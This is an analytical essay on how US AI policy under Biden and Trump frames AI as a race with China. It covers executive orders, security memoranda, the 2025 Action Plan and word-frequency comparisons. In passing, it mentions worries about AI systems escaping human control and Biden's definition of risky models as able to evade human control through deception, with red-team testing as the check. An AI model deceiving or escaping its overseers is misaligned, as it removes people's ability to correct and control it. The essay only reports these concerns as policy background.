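# China-Rivalry Framing in US AI Policy from Biden to Trump

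## The two administrations and the terms of the comparison

Since the late 2010s, American presidents of both parties have presented artificial intelligence (AI) partly as a contest with China. Donald Trump, a Republican, was president from 2017 to 2021 and returned to office on 20 January 2025. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in between. On his first day back, Trump revoked the main measure in Biden's AI policy, a 2023 executive order (a written presidential directive to federal agencies) on safe and trustworthy AI. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked it along with 77 other measures. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it national policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and required Trump's advisers to draft a plan for achieving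 it.

Both the Biden and Trump administrations wanted to stay ahead of China, though Trump revoked Biden's main AI order. How much else carried over is less clear. The answer bears on whether the contest with China has structural causes, meaning lasting conditions, such as the balance of power, that would push any president the same way.

### Framing

In *Framing*, Entman (1993) wrote that to frame something is to select "some aspects of a perceived reality" and make them more noticeable, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it picked out civil wars abroad as problems, attributed them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and favoured US support for the other side.

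Framing can change people's choices even when the options stay the same. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one programme as saving 200 lives for certain, 72 percent preferred it to a gamble, but only 22 percent did when they described the same programme as letting 400 people die. What a frame omits matters as much as what it emphasizes. In Entman's account, American elites argued before the 1991 Gulf War over whether to attack Iraq soon or give sanctions more time, and almost none of them proposed negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait. Critics who did propose it were outside the range of respectable opinion and had little effect on policy.

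Rivalry framing means presenting AI chiefly as a contest that the United States must win against China. It contains all four of Entman's elements. The problem is the possible loss of an American lead, the cause is Chinese ambition, the moral judgement sets democratic uses of AI against authoritarian ones, and the remedy is to build faster at home while keeping key technology from China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of the race idea, argues that this framing turns policy choices with several legitimate answers into "binary questions of national survival".

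Shared-threat framing presents advanced AI as a danger to all countries, which gives them reason to manage it together. It treats China as a necessary part of the solution rather than the cause of the problem. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements by Chinese and American technical and policy leaders and found experts in both countries worried about AI systems escaping human control. Governments have used this language too. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House named the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

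One government can use both framings in the same month. In November 2026, Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should stay in the loop on major military AI decisions, even as Washington was tightening a ban on Chinese companies (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

### Securitization

Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to be accepted as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures. In the theory Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security* (1998), an issue becomes a security matter when somebody with authority declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive (the "referent object", often the state) faces an existential threat, and an audience accepts both the threat and the emergency response. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) illustrates the idea by comparing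 terrorist attacks with traffic accidents, which kill far more people each year but which people take as given. Governments since 2001 have cited terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights.

Buzan and his co-authors also distinguish trying to securitize an issue from succeeding. A minister who declares an existential threat has made a "securitizing move", but the issue becomes securitized only when the relevant audience, which may be the public or other elites, agrees. Ordinary politics is the level below securitization, where an issue gets budgets, laws and debate under the usual rules.

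An official who calls AI a race with China has framed the issue, but has not necessarily securitized it. Showing securitization also requires evidence that Congress, the public or the security establishment accepted the claim and, because of it, accepted measures they would otherwise have refused. What counts as an exceptional measure is disputed, and Stritzel (2007) criticised the theory for internal tensions and vagueness. Export controls are hard to classify because governments also license sensitive exports in quiet times. A rule on chips could therefore be seen as routine administration or as an emergency measure, depending on its reach.

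The referent object, meaning the thing presented as under threat, need not be a nation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, studied 25 American texts and statements from government, technical organisations and the press. Most of the technical and scientific ones presented humanity as under threat. Theorists call this macrosecuritization, and it is close to shared-threat framing. The government texts were more mixed. Some identified an adversary and stressed urgency, while others described diffuse risks that agencies could manage with regulation and monitoring.

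China may not dominate everything Washington writes about AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms occur near one another in US, EU and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025. In the American texts, the five best-connected terms were "risk", "AI", "right", "privacy" and "automated system". The paper interprets this as a market-minded approach to managing risk sector by sector, though a selection with more defence documents might well have produced different results.

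### From the 2019 order to the 2024 election

Trump set out the goal of AI leadership in his first term, in the executive order *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* of 11 February 2019. He described continued leadership as "of paramount importance" to the country's economic and national security. He told agencies to protect American AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations" and gave officials 120 days to produce a plan for doing so, which they could classify in whole or in part. The order also committed the government to public trust, privacy and civil liberties.

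The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence identified China as the United States' competitor in AI. Congress had created the advisory commission about three years before its final report of 1 March 2021, according to CNAS's *A Solid Plan to Compete with China in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), so its work began under Trump and ended less than six weeks into Biden's presidency. Its members approved the report unanimously, according to Datanami's *National Security Commission on AI Releases Final Report to Congress* (2021). The commission had 15 members from business, academia and national security, and was led by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work wrote that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era." They described China as already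 a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, called the competition one of values as well as technology, and asked for $40 billion in federal AI research. They wanted countries to cooperate and "race together" toward goals such as new vaccines, but said the United States had to win the part of the competition that intensified its strategic rivalry with China.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells counted 696 references to China in a report by the commission, which they date to 2019, and compared the report with Biden's 2023 order. Militarization accounted for 10.67 percent of the passages they coded in the report and 1.60 percent of those in the order. Regulation accounted for 3.34 percent and 20.32 percent, respectively. They consider whether threat language belongs more to Trump's first term and risk language to Biden's, but call the evidence inconclusive, partly because Trump's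 2020 order on trustworthy AI in government does not fit that pattern. A commission on national security will write about adversaries whoever is president, so a fair comparison of the two administrations has to use the same type of document for both.

Biden kept and expanded much of what Trump had begun. The Takshashila Institution's *Continuity in Competition* recounts how he kept Trump's tariffs on more than $300 billion of Chinese imports and added more Chinese companies to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations to which US firms may not freely export. Trump's officials had aimed such measures mainly at telecommunications, and Biden's extended them to other technologies, most importantly through the chip rules of October 2022, which relied on a legal device that the Trump administration had first used against Huawei.

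The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Technology Policy* is the fullest comparison of the two presidents from before the 2024 election, and dates from when Biden was still expected to run again. It covers AI and quantum technology and reports "substantial and surprising overlap" between the administrations. Both prioritized American leadership, promoted trustworthy AI inside government, and used export controls against Chinese firms. The main differences the Institute found were in cooperation with allies and in the scope of Biden's 2023 order. It correctly identified that order's testing and reporting requirements for AI developers as something Trump might repeal if he returned to office.

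Other analyses reached similar conclusions. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024), published the day before the election, argued that Trump and his Democratic opponent, Vice President Kamala Harris, both wanted technological supremacy but disagreed about how to get it. An article in Just Security, written shortly before the inauguration, called a hard reset an illusion because agencies had built procedures and norms that no president could quickly dismantle.

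These were forecasts, and even good forecasts can come true for the wrong reasons. The overlap they described also makes it hard to treat 2025 as a clean test of partisan change, because Biden had extended policies from Trump's first term. Some of what looks like continuity from Biden to Trump may be Trump returning to his own earlier work.

### Four kinds of continuity

Two administrations can overlap in the goal they state, the rival they name, the policy instruments they use or the place they give to safety. A new administration can keep any of these and drop the rest, so each has to be compared separately.

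The stated goal counts as continuous if both administrations commit to American leadership in AI, even if the wording hardens. In 2019 Trump pledged to "sustain and enhance" the country's "leadership position", and in 2025 he applied the same verbs to its "dominance". A president who settled for parity with China, or who accepted limits on American AI in exchange for limits on Chinese AI, would have changed the goal.

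The named rival is harder to compare, because neither Trump's 2019 order nor his order of 23 January 2025 contains the word "China", though few readers would infer that he had no rival in mind. Continuity on this point means that officials of both administrations single out China as the country to beat in texts of the same kind, with orders compared to orders and speeches to speeches. Counting mentions is not enough, because a joint announcement of talks also names China. Entman made this point more generally when he criticised researchers who tally positive and negative terms without asking how prominent each one is or how it fits with the others.

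Policy instruments show continuity when the government keeps using the same kinds of legal tool against the same target with about the same strictness. Strictness matters because officials can keep a licence requirement on the books while starting to approve sales they used to refuse. The choice of instrument also does not establish the framing behind it. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a rule requiring AI companies to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that a trained system runs on, from theft by China. Even if rivalry were the only motive, the rule would still keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, which would benefit every country.

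Safety policy is continuous if the government still treats preventing harm from AI as a separate task, assigns people to it and makes some demands of developers. Here too the vocabulary can mislead. One aim of Trump's 2019 order was to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", with the stated purpose of creating new industries. An administration could keep the word "safety" and drop the obligations, or keep the testing and redirect it toward foreign threats. Chatham House expected a similar shift under either candidate, from talk of safety to talk of security, as AI grew more powerful.

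Rivalry framing in the strict sense requires only that the goal and the rival appear together. The instruments and the treatment of safety indicate how far the framing determines what officials do.

### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts Chinese access to advanced AI chips and the means of making them. |
| August 2023 | Biden orders controls on US investment in Chinese semiconductors, quantum technology and AI. |
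| 30 October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. |
| November 2023 | Britain hosts the first global AI safety summit; Harris attends. |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first formal talks on AI. |
| October 2024 | The Biden administration releases a national security memorandum on AI. |
| November 2024 | Trump wins the presidential election. Biden and Xi affirm human control over AI in the nuclear domain. |
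| 20 January 2025 | Trump takes office and revokes the 2023 order. |
| 23 January 2025 | Trump signs a new AI order and calls for an action plan within 180 days. |
| February 2025 | Vice President JD Vance speaks at the AI Action Summit in Paris. |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. |
| June 2025 | The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). |
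| July 2025 | The administration publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan". Reports suggest that it may allow H20 sales to China after all. |
| September 2026 | Xi makes a state visit to Washington; the two governments announce an AI dialogue and an incident channel. |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen that humans should stay in the loop on major military AI decisions. |

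## The 2023 executive order and its revocation

Biden signed his main AI order, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on 30 October 2023. It filled 36 pages of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The order set out eight principles, including safety, competition, workers' interests, civil rights, privacy and American leadership abroad. Most of the text assigned tasks to federal agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 540 days. Only a few provisions were meant to place duties on private companies.

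### What Biden ordered

The most important of those duties rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Biden told the secretary of commerce to use the Act to make companies report on "dual-use foundation models". He defined these as general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or evading human control through deception. A company building or planning to build such a model had to report its training plans, who held the model weights, how it protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws.

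Until the Commerce Department set its own size threshold, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster running continuously at that speed would reach the 10²⁶ threshold in about twelve days.

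These requirements only made companies disclose information. A company did not need a licence to train or release a model, and although it had to report bad test results, Biden's order set no standard that the model had to meet.

Commerce also received many of the other tasks. Biden gave its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, 270 days to write guidelines for red-team testing. He asked the department for a report on models whose weights anyone can download and for a plan to promote AI standards abroad. He also told it to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

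Biden relied mostly on existing law and agency guidance for civil rights, labour and privacy. His order required the attorney general to report on AI in sentencing, parole and policing. The housing department had to explain how fair housing law applied to tenant-screening software, and the Labor Department had to publish principles for employers on job losses, pay and the monitoring of staff. The order also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies on the president's behalf, to examine the personal data that agencies bought from brokers and to set minimum safeguards for government uses of AI that affect people's rights or safety.

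### Foreign rivals in the 2023 order

Biden did not name China in the order and mentioned rivals only briefly. He asked for a national security memorandum that would address the use of AI by "adversaries and other foreign actors", and issued it in October 2024. He aimed the cloud rules at "foreign malicious cyber actors". He used the word "competitors" for other countries only once, when he promised to promote AI safety principles "with other nations, including our competitors". This is closer to shared-threat framing than to rivalry framing, because he treated competitors as governments to persuade.

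In the 2023 order, Biden wrote that the speed of AI's progress "compels the United States to lead". He added that leadership was "not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes" and also meant developing safeguards and promoting them around the world.

Foreign rivals became more prominent as officials carried out the order. Commerce gave the reporting duty to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a permanent rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies above the thresholds would have reported every quarter on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The bureau argued that the information would help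 limit misuse by "foreign adversaries or non-state actors" and further American technological leadership. The law firm Winston & Strawn suggested in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future* that the reports would also give Washington advance notice of activities it might want to keep from China. This was the firm's inference, but a safety rule run by the export control office could have served that purpose too.

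### The orders of 20 and 23 January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's AI order through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which lists it as item (ggg), between an order on Covid vaccination and one on West Bank sanctions. He gave no reason specific to AI. In the opening section he attacks diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes, open borders and "climate extremism", but does not mention technology or China. He told his domestic and economic policy directors to review what agencies had done under all the revoked measures. He also told his national security adviser to review every Biden-era national security memorandum, including the one on AI, and to recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

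Trump gave his reasons concerning AI three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025). Its one-sentence policy section commits the United States to "global AI dominance" for the sake of "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". Trump gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit an action plan. He released the plan on 23 July, according to TIME (2025).

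The same three advisers had to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order and identify any that conflicted with the new policy or might obstruct it. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind the identified actions, or propose doing so, and grant whatever exemptions they could in the meantime. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), issued the same day, says that the 23 January order revoked Biden's. Biden's order had already been revoked by then, since the new order itself refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110". The fact sheet argues that Biden had imposed "onerous and unnecessary government control" on AI development, and that his requirements would stifle private innovation and threaten American technological leadership.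 It also calls for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". Biden had given almost the opposite justification in 2023, when he argued that the country could enjoy AI's benefits only by reducing its risks, including fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security.

### What lapsed and what remained

By January 2025 agencies had done most of what Biden had asked. They reported finishing all the 270-day tasks on schedule, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The law firm Wiley noted in *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025) that only a few deadlines, all in 2025, were outstanding when Trump took office. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* concluded that repeal in itself "had little substantive impact". That is fair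 for the one-off tasks, since the guidelines and reports agencies had published did not disappear.

It is less fair for the duties that Biden meant to continue. By January 2024, Commerce was using the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report safety-test results, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024), and Biden had wanted the reports "on an ongoing basis". The presidential instruction to demand them ended on 20 January 2025. The bureau's quarterly reporting rule was only a proposal, so it bound nobody, and the order it was meant to implement no longer existed. The Act remained law, so a later president could restore the duty without asking Congress. The instructions to complete the few unfinished tasks also lapsed, including one to establish four more national AI research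 institutes by April 2025.

OMB's memoranda stayed in force until OMB revised them. The Council on Foreign Relations expected those revisions, more than the repeal, to determine how much changed inside government. It thought Trump might keep the measures that supported American leadership and cut the reporting requirements, though he might also scrap everything and start again.

Trump initially left several of Biden's last AI measures in place. One was a January 2025 cybersecurity order that promoted AI in cyber defence. Wiley described the order as partly a response to threats from China. Another was the AI diffusion rule on chip exports. Officials decided not to enforce it shortly before it was due to take effect on 15 May, according to Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule*. The third was an order on data centres that Biden had signed six days before leaving office.

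### Biden's data centre order

The White House's *Executive Order 14141* (2025) brought Biden's language much closer to Trump's than it had been in 2023. Biden wanted the United States to build AI infrastructure fast enough to stay ahead of "competitors who, already, are racing to take the lead", and to keep adversaries from using powerful AI against the American military. "We will not let America be out-built," he said in a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Biden AI legacy could present next test for Trump and Musk*. In *Statement by the Vice President on the Executive Order*, Vice President Harris (2025) recalled the vision of AI in the public interest that she had presented at the 2023 safety summit in Britain. She argued that to achieve this vision, it was "imperative that the United States remain the global leader on AI".

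The order directed the defense and energy departments each to look for at least three federal sites that companies could lease for data centres able to train models near the state of the art. Biden wanted the centres working at full capacity by the end of 2027. Companies would have to supply enough new clean power to match each centre's electricity use hour by hour, and sign an agreement with AISI to help evaluate the security risks of models developed or run there. The departments would also weigh companies' labour standards when choosing among them.

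Bloomberg Government's *GOP Sees Opportunity for Trump in Biden's AI and Energy Order* (2025) reported before the inauguration that Republicans saw the plan as suiting some of their own goals. Trump agreed, telling reporters that he would like to see federal land opened for data centres (Shivaram, 2025, *Trump has tossed a lot of Biden policies*). That same week, while announcing Stargate, a private data centre project, he said that "China is a competitor and others are competitors" and that the country had to get the centres built. His written order two days later did not mention China, but given these remarks, the omission is weak evidence of whom he had in mind.

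Trump revoked Biden's data centre order on 23 July 2025 through the White House's *Executive Order 14318* (2025). He also told the interior, energy and defense departments to make federal land available for data centres. He dropped the clean-power conditions, offered financial support for projects including gas and coal power equipment, and told officials to create new exemptions from environmental review. In *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the White House objected to the "pages of DEI and climate" requirements in Biden's order. The revocation also ended the requirement for an agreement with AISI, which was unrelated to DEI or climate.

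### A new goal or new means

Trump's fact sheet of 23 January is strong evidence that he kept the goal of American leadership. Officials objected that Biden's rules endangered the country's lead and presented the new order as a continuation of Trump's 2019 order. Biden had written that responsible innovation would "allow the United States to lead in AI". The two presidents seem to have disagreed about whether safety rules help or hinder American leadership. The data centre orders fit this reading, since Trump kept the plan to use federal land but removed Biden's conditions.

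But leadership was only one of Biden's goals, and the revocation changed some of those goals as well as the means of reaching them. Biden wrote in 2023 that his administration "cannot—and will not—tolerate" AI that disadvantages people who already lack equal opportunity, and he did not make that commitment depend on whether it helped the United States compete. In Trump's January order, civil rights, privacy and workers' interests matter only so far as they belong to "human flourishing", which he left undefined, and agencies had to reconsider any protection that might stand in the way of dominance. Trump also dropped Biden's idea that leadership includes developing safeguards with other countries.

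Neither Biden's 2023 order nor Trump's replacement names a rival, so neither uses rivalry framing in the strict sense. Biden's later data centre order comes closest, describing unnamed competitors as "racing to take the lead", so part of the change in language between 2023 and 2025 happened before Trump took office.

Legal texts are good evidence of what a president has committed the government to do and which powers he has used. Those commitments are fragile, because Biden's 2023 order and Trump's replacement both end with a clause denying anyone the right to enforce them in court, and a later president can revoke such orders. The texts are much weaker evidence of motive. Trump's officials cited a threat to American leadership, but they also wrote that he was "fulfilling his promise" to revoke Biden's order, and the documents don't show which reason mattered more.

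Under the reporting duty, for example, the government learned who was training powerful models and how well they guarded the weights against theft. A president intent on beating China might have wanted that information. Trump may have thought the burden on American companies would hurt the country in that contest more than the information would help. He may equally have wanted to revoke Biden's order whatever it contained, and item (ggg) is compatible with both explanations.

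## Race language in the 2024 security memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan

Presidential orders rarely give more than a few sentences of reasons. Biden explained his AI strategy at much greater length in his national security memorandum of October 2024, as did Trump's advisers in the administration's Action Plan of July 2025. Biden addressed his memorandum to the departments responsible for defence, intelligence and diplomacy and gave them deadlines, while Trump's advisers wrote the Action Plan for the public and filled it with recommendations. Some of the difference in tone must come from these differences in audience and purpose. A memorandum that Trump signed in June 2026, on the same subject as Biden's, helps to show how much.

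### Biden's memorandum

Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, known as NSM-25, on 24 October 2024. It is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). A classified annex covers further matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI.

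Biden's 2024 security memorandum set three objectives. The United States would lead the world in developing "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", its security agencies would use powerful AI with safeguards, and the country would work with allies on an international framework for governing AI.

To meet the first objective, Biden told agencies to attract skilled foreigners, build computing facilities faster and protect AI companies from foreign spies. He made AISI the government's main contact with developers and gave it 180 days to try to test at least two frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of the time) before their release. For the second, he ordered a common framework that would prohibit some uses of AI by security agencies and set minimum precautions for others. For the third, he gave the State Department 120 days to write a strategy for promoting international norms,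 with guidance on how to deal with competitors.

### Trump's Action Plan

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race". Trump's advisers on science (Michael Kratsios), AI and crypto (David Sacks), and national security (Marco Rubio) signed the introduction. Their request for public suggestions drew more than 10,000 comments, according to the R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*. The plan contains over 90 federal actions, as the law firm Katten noted in *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

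The 2025 Action Plan groups its actions under three "pillars". The first, on innovation, covers cutting regulation, encouraging openly available models, spreading AI through government and industry, and funding research. The second, on infrastructure, includes data centres, the electricity grid, chip factories and the workers to build them. The third, on international diplomacy and security, combines exports of American AI to allies with tighter controls on what adversaries can buy. It also includes testing models for security risks and preventing the misuse of biology.

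Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio open the 2025 Action Plan by describing a race for "global dominance" in AI, which they say the country and its allies must win "just like we won the space race". The comparison suggests a contest with one main opponent and a finish line. It fits poorly with their reason for racing, which is that whoever has the largest "AI ecosystem" will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. A country would have to keep defending that advantage. They do not say what would count as having won, and within a single paragraph they write of both achieving dominance and retaining it.

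### The replacement of Biden's memorandum

Before the inauguration, *The National Security Memo on AI* (Shaw, 2025) pointed out that Trump could cancel NSM-25 on his first day. Trump ordered a review instead, and the memorandum remained in effect for more than 16 months after Biden left office. On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum and its accompanying guidance.

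Trump organized the new policy around adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. He told security agencies to bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to make sure no company could, without the government's approval, disable or alter a system that soldiers depend on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies. He also offered AI companies help against "distillation attacks", in which a rival copies a model's abilities by training another model on its output.

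The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) accuses NSM-25 of burdening the government with "ideological mandates" and of encouraging dependence on single suppliers. The wording of Biden's text offers little support for the second charge, since it asked procurement officials to simplify their rules so that the government would have "access to a wide range of AI systems". The charge more likely stems from later events. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, by Nguyen and Horowitz, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, connects the new contract terms to a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on using its model in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

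### Counting the words

*Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles et al., 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined the rhetoric of AI rivalry before either strategy existed. It compared four popular ways of presenting AI: as a competition between great powers, as killer robots, as an economic gold rush and as a world without work. CSET searched more than seven million articles from 2012 to 2020 in the LexisNexis database and reported that the competition frame was the most common of the four. This result concerns public discussion, and officials may write differently.

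Studies of official texts have mostly measured things other than race language. Guo and Zhang's map of related terms shows how officials connect ideas, but it is a poor guide to how often they invoke a rival. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, a paper from July 2026, scores sections of the Action Plan against a rubric for judging policies, using cosine similarity, a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. A passage can score highly because it covers the same subjects as the rubric, whether or not it presents them as a race.

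Counting words is cruder but addresses the question more directly. Biden's memorandum and the Action Plan are each about 10,000 words, and Trump's memorandum is about 2,600. The figures in brackets are approximate rates per 1,000 words.

| Term | Biden's memorandum, 2024 | Action Plan, 2025 | Trump's memorandum, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "China", "Chinese" | 0 | 5 (0.5) | 0 |
| "race" (noun) | 0 | 7 (0.7) | 0 |
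| "dominance" | 0 | 6 (0.6) | 0 |
| "competitor(s)" | 6 (0.6) | 3 (0.3) | 2 (0.8) |
| "adversary", "adversaries" | 2 (0.2) | 14 (1.4) | 3 (1.2) |
| "human rights" | 22 (2.2) | 0 | 0 |

The count excludes titles, contents pages, footnotes and the word "dominance" in the name of the National Energy Dominance Council. One of the seven uses of "race" refers to the space race.

Trump's own security memorandum, in the third column, avoids "China", "race" and "dominance" just as Biden's did, although Trump's advisers had used all three words freely a year earlier. The genre of the security memorandum therefore probably explains much of their absence from Biden's text. This makes it much less certain that US policy turned sharply toward rivalry under Trump, as the first two columns seem to show.

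The two memoranda still differ in two ways. Trump used "adversary" at several times Biden's rate, though three occurrences in a short text are a weak basis for a rate. He also dropped the phrase "human rights". He promised to respect civil liberties and privacy, but tied them only to the American Constitution and American law, while Biden had also invoked international law.

Subject matter affects the Action Plan's figures too. Ten of its 14 references to adversaries are in the third pillar, which covers exports, controls and foreign models. Biden's memorandum left out his chip controls, which he had set in Commerce Department rules. A count also misses any competitor that a document refers to without naming. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that "every background conversation" with Biden's top officials "came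 back to China". This is a journalistic summary of private talk, but it is good reason not to read the zero in Biden's column as indifference.

Soon after Biden signed his memorandum, commentators described it in terms he had not used. Castro (2024), in *National Security Reminds Policymakers What Is at Stake for the United States*, took it as a sign that the administration was serious about the danger of losing "the global AI race". Soliman, in *To counter China, Trump's administration should build on Biden AI memo*, treated it as a strategy against Beijing that Trump should keep. Trump's replacement for the memorandum had a similar reception. The Next Web's headline, *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*, named China, although Trump's text condemns distillation without naming a country. Officials seem able to rely on rivalry framing without stating it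 in full, because their audience already knows who the rival is.

### Leadership, dominance and China

Biden's 2024 memorandum and Trump's 2025 Action Plan describe America's position in much the same way. The memorandum says that the country has "a head start in AI" and that competitors are "working hard to catch up". The Action Plan says that America leads in models, computing hardware and data centres, and needs to innovate faster than its competitors. According to both documents, America could lose its lead if the government fails to act.

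The 2024 memorandum and the 2025 Action Plan differed on the purpose of a US lead in AI. In the memorandum, Biden said American success would be judged partly by "preeminence" in technology and partly by the country's role in building global norms and institutions, which he treated as work to be done alongside technological competition. He thought that losing the technological edge would also weaken human rights and democracy abroad. In the Action Plan, Trump's advisers wrote that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set the standards, which they presented largely as a reward for winning the competition.

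Both documents call for "trustworthy" AI, but the word means something different in each. Biden's memorandum paired it with safety and security, and its voluntary model tests could cover privacy, discrimination and freedom of expression. Trump's Action Plan applied it to systems that are "free from ideological bias" and pursue "objective truth". The plan told the government's standards agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. It also extended this domestic complaint about political slant to the rivalry with China, asking the agency to study whether Chinese models repeat Chinese Communist Party talking points.

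That study accounts for two of the Action Plan's five uses of "China" or "Chinese". Another two are in a section on Chinese influence in international bodies. The fifth is at the start of the second pillar, where Trump's advisers complain that the United States has barely expanded its energy supply since the 1970s, while China has quickly enlarged its grid. They say that AI dominance depends on reversing this. This passage is rivalry framing in the strict sense because it includes both the goal and a named rival. The introduction contains most of the race language but does not name an opponent.

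### Chips, energy and foreign talent

Both administrations regarded computing power as the basis of the American lead. Biden wrote that the country had to keep developing the most sophisticated AI chips and building the most advanced facilities to run them. He told the White House chief of staff's office to coordinate faster permitting and better incentives for power generation, transmission lines and fibre-optic cables. He asked his economic advisers to assess the country's strengths in chip design, manufacturing and packaging.

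The White House pursued the same buildout in 2025 with fewer conditions. On the day the plan appeared, Trump ordered measures on federal land and environmental review. His advisers also wanted to stop existing power plants from closing too early and to connect geothermal, nuclear and other sources that can supply electricity on demand. Neither administration questioned the need to build quickly, but they disagreed over climate. Biden had listed clean energy and required the work to be consistent with American climate goals, while Trump's advisers rejected "radical climate dogma".

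The Action Plan goes much further than the memorandum (NSM-25) on export controls. Trump's advisers proposed using location checks on advanced chips to detect whether they had reached "countries of concern", working with intelligence agencies to trace smuggling, and extending export controls from complete chipmaking machines to their component systems. Soliman criticized Biden for leaving export controls out of the memorandum, given how much Biden's China strategy relied on them. But Biden's Commerce Department had been restricting chip sales for two years, so the omission is weak evidence of his policy as a whole.

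The two strategies' methods differ most clearly on immigration. Biden's White House called it "a national security priority" to let highly skilled foreigners enter and work in the country, because American AI depended heavily on immigrants. Biden ordered officials to find ways to speed up their visas. Trump's advisers wrote at length about training electricians and retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, and recommended recruiting leading researchers into government, but included no visa measures. The Diplomat's *In Some Ways, Trump's New AI Action Plan Actually Looks Familiar* attributed their silence on talent to a split between Trump's technology backers and his wider base. If so, domestic politics kept the administration from using one of the more obvious ways to compete with China.

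### Allies and international rules

Biden saw allies as an advantage over competitors and told the Pentagon to examine which countries could develop and use military AI with the United States. Trump's advisers also wanted a lasting alliance, but mainly with countries that would buy American technology. They proposed that industry consortia assemble complete packages of American chips, models, software and applications for countries "willing to join America's AI alliance". They argued that these countries would turn to America's rivals if Washington failed to meet the demand.

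In return for membership, the White House wanted allies to follow American export controls and avoid selling adversaries what American companies could not. It recommended using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule against countries that supplied those goods. The rule extends American export law to certain goods made abroad with American technology. The Biden administration had used it too, so the main change was that the White House threatened allies with it more openly.

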